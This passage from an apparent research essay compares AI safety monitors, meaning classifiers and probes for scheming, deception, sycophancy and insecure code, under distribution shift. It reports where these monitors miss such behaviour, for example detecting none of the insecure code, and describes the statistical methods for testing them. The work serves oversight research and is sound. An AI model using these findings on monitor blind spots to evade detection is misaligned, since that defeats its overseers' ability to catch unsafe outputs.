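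The classifiers built on six different models nonetheless kept nearly the same order on average.

| Underlying model | Familiar failures | Average of seven new kinds | Sycophancy | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 32.9% | 50.6% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 31.3% | 49.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 28.5% | 55.7% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 24.0% | 44.8% | 19.1% |
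| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 21.4% | 35.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 21.5% | 40.6% | 35.8% |

The order of the averages changes only at the bottom, where there is a practical tie, but the order is less stable on individual kinds of failure. The smallest Qwen classifier, which was the worst on familiar failures, detected 35.8% of the scheming conversations, while a version with about twenty times as many parameters detected 24.8%. With 1,006 conversations in the set, that gap is too large to be explained by the choice of conversations, though retraining might change it. All six classifiers detected 0.0% of the insecure code, so their order on other failures doesn't help an operator who is worried about insecure code.

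MOOD also compares two monitors that perform similarly until the inputs change. Feng and colleagues combined the Gemma 2 9B classifier with a detector of unusual inputs. The detector records the average activations on safe training conversations and how those activations vary together, then measures how far a new conversation lies from that pattern (its Mahalanobis distance). The combined score is the classifier's score plus a multiple of this distance. The team chose the largest multiple that didn't lower detection of familiar failures, so the two monitors were bound to perform similarly on those failures. The classifier alone detected 90.8% and the combination 91.3%, a difference of about four conversations out of 784.

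The combination detected more of every new kind of failure, with an average of 38.1%. But it also raised false alarms on 98.4% of 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, while the classifier alone raised none. A test on familiar conversations would give an operator almost no reason to prefer one monitor over the other, although the combination would be nearly useless for Swahili speakers. Once the team knew about the problem, adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6%.

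The team tested whether more varied training makes the similarity premise safer. It trained one classifier on the original data plus six of the new kinds of failure, and tested it on the seventh. It compared this classifier with a group of separate classifiers, each trained on just one of the six, and counted a conversation as detected if any of the group flagged it. If variety itself taught a classifier to generalise, the single classifier should have detected clearly more. It did for scheming and for one of the two forms of tool deception, but for most kinds of failure the two approaches did about equally well.

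### Five probes on familiar and new data

How much the classifiers' ranking changes seems to depend on how far the new data are from the old. Bajwa and Poesio tested five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Three used logistic regression, and two used the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The probes also differed in whether they used the last token, an average over all tokens or a learned weighting of the tokens. The table gives their AUROCs.

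| Probe | High-stakes, familiar | High-stakes, new | Deception, familiar | Deception, new | Sycophancy, familiar | Sycophancy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, last token | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.948 | 0.669 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Class averages, all tokens | 0.962 | 0.737 | 1.000 | 0.654 | 0.928 | 0.802 |
| Logistic, last token | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.996 | 0.554 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
| Logistic, all tokens | 0.993 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.706 | 0.970 | 0.825 |
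| Logistic, learned weights | 0.996 | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.657 | 0.974 | 0.861 |

The new sycophancy examples concern arithmetic, but they follow the same template as the training data, in which a professor states a belief and the model agrees or disagrees. The same three probes lead on both sets. The high-stakes data changed from single synthetic prompts to real conversations with several turns. On the conversations, the probe with learned weights lost its lead, and the logistic probe that reads only the last token fell from third place to last, though it nearly tied with the other last-token probe.

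For deception, the probe that ranked last of the five on familiar data came second on the new set. The ranking may have changed partly because the two sets treat different things as deception. In the training examples, the model's words are identical in the honest and deceptive versions, and only its instructions differ. In the new set, the model plays a character, and the answer itself is either honest or a lie. On another set, which also keeps the wording identical across versions, four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95, though that set has only 54 examples.

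Detection at a low false-alarm rate fell much further than the AUROC. The high-stakes probe with learned weights detected 94.4% of familiar cases at a 1% false-alarm rate but only 7.3% of the new ones, even with a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the new conversations. That was still the highest detection rate of the five, although the probe ranked second by AUROC.

Monitors that perform equally well on familiar data can differ on new data, as the sycophancy results show. On familiar data, the three leading probes each detected about 86% of sycophantic replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the new arithmetic questions, the probe based on class averages at the last token detected 20.0%, while the other two detected 5.2% and 5.0%. A developer who found no difference on familiar data and chose by cost could have picked a probe that detected only about a quarter as many sycophantic replies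 on the new questions as the best one.

### When rankings persist

There is considerable evidence that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on new data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared a wide range of classifiers on both kinds of data, mostly images. Accuracy on the new data correlated strongly with accuracy on the familiar data across architectures, training settings, amounts of training data and training times. This held for variants of the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet image collections, for satellite images and for wildlife photographs. The relationship was also more precise than existing theory would predict.

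The correlation was weaker in some cases, including images of tissue samples and some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the data. Damien Teney and colleagues later reported that accuracy on familiar and new data can be inversely related on some real-world datasets.

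Some rankings in the monitor studies do persist. In the Gemini study, the plain attention probe had a lower error rate than the mean-pooled linear probe on all nine test sets. In MOOD, ranking the monitors by their averages gave almost the same order as ranking them by how well they detected familiar failures. A developer who knows only that A did much better than B in testing can reasonably expect A to do better on similar traffic too.

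A strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data across many classifiers is weak evidence that two classifiers with similar accuracy will keep their order. Suppose that accuracy on familiar data is spread evenly from 50% to 95%, and accuracy on new data follows a straight line with a slope of 1, apart from random deviations with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The correlation is 0.99. Two classifiers 5 points apart on familiar data would almost always keep their order, but two that are 1 point apart would swap places about a third of the time. Developers usually need significance tests to separate candidates that are close. A larger test set of familiar data can establish that the 1-point gap is real, but it doesn't reduce the deviations on new data.

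Accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a monitor catches rare unsafe outputs. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, a monitor that catches every unsafe output and one that catches none can differ in accuracy by as little as 0.1 percentage points. A group of monitors' accuracies on the old and new distributions could therefore lie almost exactly on a line even if the order of their miss rates changed completely. Unsafe outputs are needed to test whether that order holds, and the closest evidence, from the Gemini test sets and MOOD, is mixed.

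## Ways to compare monitors across distributions

A paired test on one sample can't show whether the better monitor will stay ahead on new data. Developers can learn more by testing on deliberately different data, calculating how large a shift would reverse the result, or continuing the comparison while the monitors are in use. All of these need either more data or an assumption about how the distribution might change.

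### A deliberately different test set

Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, formalised a method that researchers had long used informally. It has six steps:

1. Divide the experimental conditions into a calibration design and a generalisation design that differs from it on purpose.
2. Fit each model to data from the calibration design.
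3. Check that the parameter estimates are precise.
4. Fix the parameters, calculate each model's predictions for the generalisation design, and check that the predictions differ enough to tell the models apart.
5. Measure how far each model's predictions are from the data in the generalisation design.
6. Choose the model with the smallest gap.

In cross-validation, by contrast, the training and test data come from the same design, so with a large sample the two sets are almost identical statistically. Cross-validation then adds little to comparing how well the models fit their training data, and tends to favour the more complex model.

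One of Busemeyer and Wang's examples compares three models of how people choose between gambles. They simulated choices from a fourth model, which they had fitted to students' real choices. The calibration design had 17 gambles with small to medium payoffs, and the generalisation design had 12 with large payoffs. The table shows each model's misfit relative to the model that generated the data. The calibration figures include the AIC penalty for parameters.

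| Model | Parameters | Misfit, calibration gambles | Misfit, large payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 1 | 841 | 6,420 |
| Overly complex | 6 | 45 | 74,216 |
| Based on a sound principle | 2 | 177 | 272 |

The complex model performed best on the first design and by far the worst on the second. The two-parameter model was wrong in detail, but unlike the other two, it included the effect of variable payoffs on people's choices.

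A monitor developer can choose the second design to match a shift that seems likely in deployment. Kramár and colleagues effectively did this by training probes on short prompts and testing them on long ones. The fourth step is particularly useful because it needs no labels. If two monitors give nearly the same scores on thousands of unlabelled long prompts, labelling those prompts won't show which monitor is better.

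The method assumes that the same parameters apply in both designs, which matches how an operator will use a frozen monitor. It also makes the riskier assumption that the chosen design resembles the distribution the monitor will be used on. A good result on long prompts is little evidence of a good result on disguised ones. The original method also has no significance test. A developer can apply a paired test to the new cases, but that test accounts only for chance in which cases were chosen, not for the choice of design.

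The test data also has to be new to both the monitor and its developer. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in the refusal data also appeared in the official training set. On the other 762, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection under the 5% false-alarm limit by 8.3 percentage points, compared with 10.6 on the full set. A developer who adjusts a monitor after seeing its results on long prompts likewise needs another unseen test set for the next comparison.

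### Data sources as the sampling unit

With several unfamiliar data sources, a developer can also estimate how much the difference between two monitors varies from one source to another. Suppose the developer tests monitors A and B on 500 unsafe outputs from each of eight sources that neither was trained on, and B's miss rate minus A's is +6, +4, +5, −3, +7, +2, −8 and +3 percentage points. A has fewer misses on average, unlike in the earlier sample of 100 unsafe outputs.

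The mean difference is 2.0 points. The eight values have a standard deviation of 5.07, so the standard error of their mean is 5.07/√8 = 1.79 and t = 2.0/1.79 = 1.1. If we instead pool all 4,000 outputs and the monitors disagree on 10% of them, A is right on 240 of those 400 and B on the other 160, so McNemar's test gives z = 80/√400 = 4.0.

| | 4,000 pooled outputs | 8 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
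| Standard error | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Test statistic | z = 4.0 | t = 1.1 |
| p-value | 0.00006 | 0.30 |
| 95% interval | 1.0 to 3.0 | −2.2 to 6.2 |

Both calculations are correct. The pooled test gives strong evidence that A misses fewer unsafe outputs on future traffic that mixes these same eight sources equally. The source-level test compares the monitors on average over all the sources from which these eight came, and eight are too few to tell which monitor is better on that average. The difference on a single new source is even more uncertain, with a 95% prediction interval from about −11 to +15 points.

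More outputs per source would hardly help. With 500 outputs per source, chance within a source contributes a standard deviation of only 1.4 points, and most of the rest is real variation between sources. Unlimited outputs from the same eight sources would reduce the standard error only from 1.79 to about 1.72. The developer would need about 50 sources to have 80% power to detect an average difference of 2 points.

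The result also depends heavily on the source where A did 8 points worse. Without it, the mean is 3.4 points, t is 2.7 and the p-value is about 0.03. Dropping the source for that reason would be a mistake, because it is probably the most informative of the eight. Finding out why A failed there could help the developer predict where else it will fail.

The main objection to this test is that it treats the available sources as independent draws from the same population as future ones, which they aren't. Researchers publish the datasets they can collect, and many datasets copy prompts from one another or use the same attack methods. Future attackers may also do something that none of the eight sources contains. I think the source-level interval still reflects the uncertainty better than the pooled one, but it is better read as a rough minimum for the uncertainty than as a 95% guarantee.

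Gao used a similar approach for high-stakes inputs, resampling whole medical specialties rather than single inputs. Under the 10% false-alarm limit, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection by 7.6 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 22.1.

### Reweighting to a known mix

When the operator knows how the traffic will change, the developer can reweight the old data to resemble the new traffic. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) notes that this is the typical approach in work on adapting models to a known target domain. To compare monitors, the developer weights each case by its group's share of the new traffic divided by that group's share of the sample, then calculates the weighted mean loss difference and its standard error.

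In the sample of 1,000 outputs that A and B scored, 600 were short and 400 were long, with mean differences (B minus A) of +0.06 and −0.04. Suppose the operator expects 30% of future outputs to be short. Short outputs get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and long ones 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The new mean is

0.3 × 0.06 − 0.7 × 0.04 = −0.010,

with a standard error of 0.009. Then z = −1.1, so A's significant lead becomes an insignificant lead for B, without a single new label.

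This weighting assumes that short outputs in the new traffic are like short outputs in the sample, and that long ones are like long ones. If the model's new reports differ from the old long outputs in anything besides how common they are, the weights don't correct for it. Large weights also make the result imprecise. If a kind of output makes up 1% of the sample of 1,000 but 50% of the new traffic, ten outputs determine half of the result, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted outputs.

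If the developer doesn't know which groups of texts will become more common, they can compute the weights from a classifier trained to tell old texts from new ones. Training the classifier requires a sample of the new texts but no safety labels.

### Worst-case comparisons

When the new mix of cases is unknown, the developer can limit how much it may change and find the least favourable result for monitor A within that limit. Suppose the new distribution may weight any case at most G times as heavily as the old one. The result is worst for A when the maximum weight goes to the cases where A does worst compared with monitor B. A share 1/G of the cases then receives all the weight, so the worst mean difference is the average over the least favourable 1/G of cases.

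*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) uses this result to evaluate a single model on every subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share of the data. The same formula applies to a loss difference. With G = 10, the worst case for A is the average over the tenth of the sample least favourable to it. The unsafe outputs make up a tenth of the sample and average −0.16, so the least favourable tenth must average −0.16 or lower. If the differences are roughly normal, it averages about −0.42. A's overall advantage of 0.02 could therefore reverse under a shift of this size.

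Even much smaller shifts could erase A's lead. Under the same normal assumption, removing the 3.5% of outputs most favourable to A would be enough, which corresponds to G = 1.04. Such a shift may not be realistic, because it selects outputs by how the monitors happened to do on them. Li and colleagues therefore let the user choose the attributes that define a subpopulation, such as prompt length. They use one part of the data to estimate the expected loss for each combination of attributes, then average the worst tail on another part, correcting for errors in the first estimate.

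If only the share of short outputs changes, A's lead over B disappears at G = 1.5, when long outputs rise from 40% to 60% of the total. This guarantees that, apart from sampling error, A is at least as good as B on every mix of lengths that makes up at least two thirds of the original distribution.

Choosing G requires judgement. Li and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of the smallest group that the user wants to protect. In data on doses of a blood thinner, for example, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5% of the patients, which gives G = 20.

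Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, measure the smallest shift that would change the sign of a result. They take every distribution under which the mean would be zero, find the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence D from the original, and report e⁻ᴰ. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough. For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the s-value is

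e^(−μ²/(2σ²)),

which is e^(−0.0032) = 0.997 for A and B. The number of cases doesn't appear in this formula. A million outputs with the same mean and standard deviation would raise z from 2.53 to 80 but leave the s-value at 0.997.

The s-value can also be restricted to changes in one variable. The table applies both measures to A's lead.

| What may change | Change that erases A's lead | G needed | s-value |
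|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of individual outputs | Loss of the 3.5% most favourable to A | 1.04 | 0.997 |
| Length | Short outputs fall from 60% to 40% | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Base rate | Unsafe outputs rise from 10% to 20% | 2 | 0.96 |

Whether the result is more sensitive to length or to the base rate depends on which of the two measures is used. Doubling a small group's weight requires a large G but moves only a tenth of the total weight. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a warning, though they expect the main use to be ranking results by stability. If the loss difference is normally distributed, an s-value below 0.6 requires a mean slightly larger than the standard deviation, and few comparisons between competent monitors are likely to have a mean that large.

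Developers can make worst-case bounds less pessimistic by specifying how the distribution is likely to change. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) uses only the original data to estimate the worst loss over a chosen set of plausible shifts, such as limited changes in how often doctors order a test. According to the paper, if the shifts are small enough, a model from standard training may do better than one built to withstand arbitrarily large shifts. A developer choosing between an ordinary monitor and a robust one could face the same trade-off.

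Some evidence suggests that such bounds can be accurate when the developer identifies the right kind of shift. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) used data from one hospital, where doctors ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients, to estimate a model's worst-case accuracy if ordering patterns changed. At a second hospital, where the rate was 23%, the model's accuracy was about equal to the worst-case estimate for a shift of that size. This evidence comes from a single pair of hospitals, though, and the researchers knew which variable had changed.

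Neither reweighting nor a worst-case bound covers kinds of input that were never sampled. Both methods change the weights of cases in the sample, so a kind of attack with no sampled cases has zero weight, and multiplying by G leaves it at zero.

### Comparing monitors during use

The most direct way to compare two monitors on new traffic is to run both on it and label some of the outputs. Operators who do this will want to check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the rate of false rejections, because each check is another chance to cross the significance threshold. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021), commonly used tests at the 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis up to 15% of the time when the user could stop early.

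Henzi and Ziegel instead treat the comparison as a series of bets. Suppose the null hypothesis is that B's expected log loss, given what is known beforehand, is no higher than A's on any output. On one output, B gives a 9% probability of "unsafe" and A gives 5%. Their expected losses are equal if the true probability is 6.8%, and A's is lower if the true probability is below that. A statistician with a capital of 1 bets half of it that the output is safe, at odds that are fair if the true probability is 6.8%. The capital grows by 3.7% if the output is safe and halves if it is unsafe.

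If B is at least as good every time, no betting strategy can make the capital grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The operator can therefore check after every label and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the capital reaches 20. If A and B kept giving these two probabilities, reaching 20 would take 84 safe outputs in a row. The guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the traffic changes. The test has lower power than one with a fixed sample size, although in Henzi and Ziegel's study of rain forecasts both approaches led to the same conclusions.

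Rejecting the null hypothesis that B is always at least as good as A shows only that A is sometimes better. Since A does better on short outputs and B on long ones, an operator could eventually reject both this hypothesis and its reverse by betting on short outputs in one test and long ones in the other. The test is most useful for checking whether a new monitor improves on an established one in at least some situations.

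Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test the average difference instead. They calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, contain the true average difference at every point in time. An operator can stop the comparison whenever the interval excludes zero. They compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with forecasts from betting odds for 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019. The sequence favoured the betting odds from about the 10,000th game onwards.

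Choe and Ramdas's main method requires bounded scores, so it doesn't apply directly to log loss. A developer could use squared error instead, or stop the monitors from giving probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Choe and Ramdas also offer a large-sample version for unbounded scores. The average difference covers only the outputs seen so far. If attackers change their methods next week, the interval will start to reflect the change after the operator has labelled some of the new attacks.

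A second monitor running silently also isn't tested on the attacks people would use against it if it were deployed. An operator could assign users at random to one monitor or the other, but attackers with several accounts would see both.

### The cost of labels

Someone usually has to read an output to label it as safe or unsafe for evaluating a monitor, whereas anyone can see whether a weather or baseball forecast was right. If one output in 10,000 is unsafe, finding 100 unsafe outputs by random sampling takes about a million labels.

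The operator can compare detection rates by labeling only the outputs on which the monitors disagree, but there can be many of these. Suppose a million outputs include 100 unsafe ones, and each monitor raises 10,000 alarms, 6,000 of them shared. The monitors then disagree on 8,000 outputs. If, as in the earlier sample, A alone catches 4 unsafe outputs and B alone catches 10, only 14 of those 8,000 are informative. Labeling all 8,000 at a minute each takes 133 hours, and the difference between the monitors is not statistically significant.

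Estimating the miss rates is harder because some unsafe outputs trigger neither monitor. If the remaining 986,000 outputs include 10 of these, a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 on average. Operators can instead label suspicious outputs more often than others and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. This requires fewer labels if the misses look somewhat suspicious. If they don't, a miss found among outputs sampled at a rate of one in 1,000 counts as 1,000 misses, which makes the estimate very unstable.

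If the operator inserts test attacks into the traffic, their labels are already known, so there is no need to search for attacks. But the operator has then chosen the distribution of attacks, and the result may not apply to real ones.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Some operators care more about keeping an error rate below a limit than about which monitor is better. Schirmer and colleagues set a threshold with risk control, a family of methods that use labelled calibration cases to guarantee such a limit. Their monitor scores an output repeatedly as the language model writes it and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm at any point.

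They use two versions of the guarantee. The weaker one limits the expected false-alarm rate, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With n safe calibration outputs, of which k trigger an alarm, it requires

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

For a limit of 5% and 199 safe outputs, k can be at most 9. The stronger guarantee requires the rate to stay below the limit for, say, 95% of possible calibration sets. With an exact binomial bound, k could then be at most 4. This makes the threshold stricter, so the monitor detects fewer unsafe outputs, but the stronger guarantee may still be preferable when one violation would be serious.

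The same procedure can limit the miss rate instead. The developer then counts misses among labelled unsafe outputs. For a 5% limit, the weaker guarantee requires at least 19 such outputs and the stronger one requires 59, as in the earlier calculation of minimum sample sizes. The procedure then doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments on mathematical reasoning, low limits on misses led to high false-alarm rates.

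A monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm rate can still miss many unsafe outputs. Schirmer and colleagues controlled false alarms on two sets of harmful exchanges. On one set, a scorer trained for that kind of data detected nearly all unsafe outputs, but on the other, the general-purpose Llama Guard detected less than 80%. They also tested two ways to detect wrong answers to mathematics problems, with false alarms limited to about 30%. Using a separate scoring model caught over 90% of the wrong answers, while using the answering model's own token probabilities caught around 50%.

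These guarantees require calibration cases that are exchangeable with the cases in use, meaning roughly that both come from the same distribution. The thresholds in Gao's audit also had a high-confidence guarantee, but the rate on the AgentDojo data was still nearly twice the 10% limit. Gao points out that more calibration data can make it possible to certify a threshold but can't make the calibration and deployment distributions match.

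The most practical way to use risk control in a comparison across distributions is probably to recalibrate both monitors on the new traffic. Safe outputs are plentiful there, so a few hundred labels may be enough to give both monitors the same guaranteed false-alarm rate. Comparing their detection rates still requires unsafe outputs from the new traffic.

### Detecting a change in behaviour

An operator who can't label outputs continuously can test whether anything has changed and label more outputs when it has. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test. The same prompts go to an original model and a possibly changed one, and an automatic scorer rates each reply, for example for toxicity. A small neural network is trained to bet on differences between the two sets of scores. As in Henzi and Ziegel's method, the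 test stops when the capital reaches 20, which limits false positives to 5% however often the operator checks. The operator can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning them, and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 replies. It needed fewer replies, often only hundreds, to detect versions that had changed more.

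An operator could compare a model before and after an update by sending both versions the same prompts and using a monitor's own score as the behaviour score. To also detect changes in users' requests, the operator would have to compare old traffic with new traffic instead. Neither comparison requires people to label outputs.

But a detected change may be harmless, such as a move to longer replies, and it doesn't show whether either monitor now makes more errors. A harmful change can also go undetected. Suppose that after an update, 1% of a model's outputs contain insecure code, and the monitor gives this code the same low scores as ordinary code. The distribution of scores stays the same, so the test can't detect the change, even though the monitor misses all the new failures.
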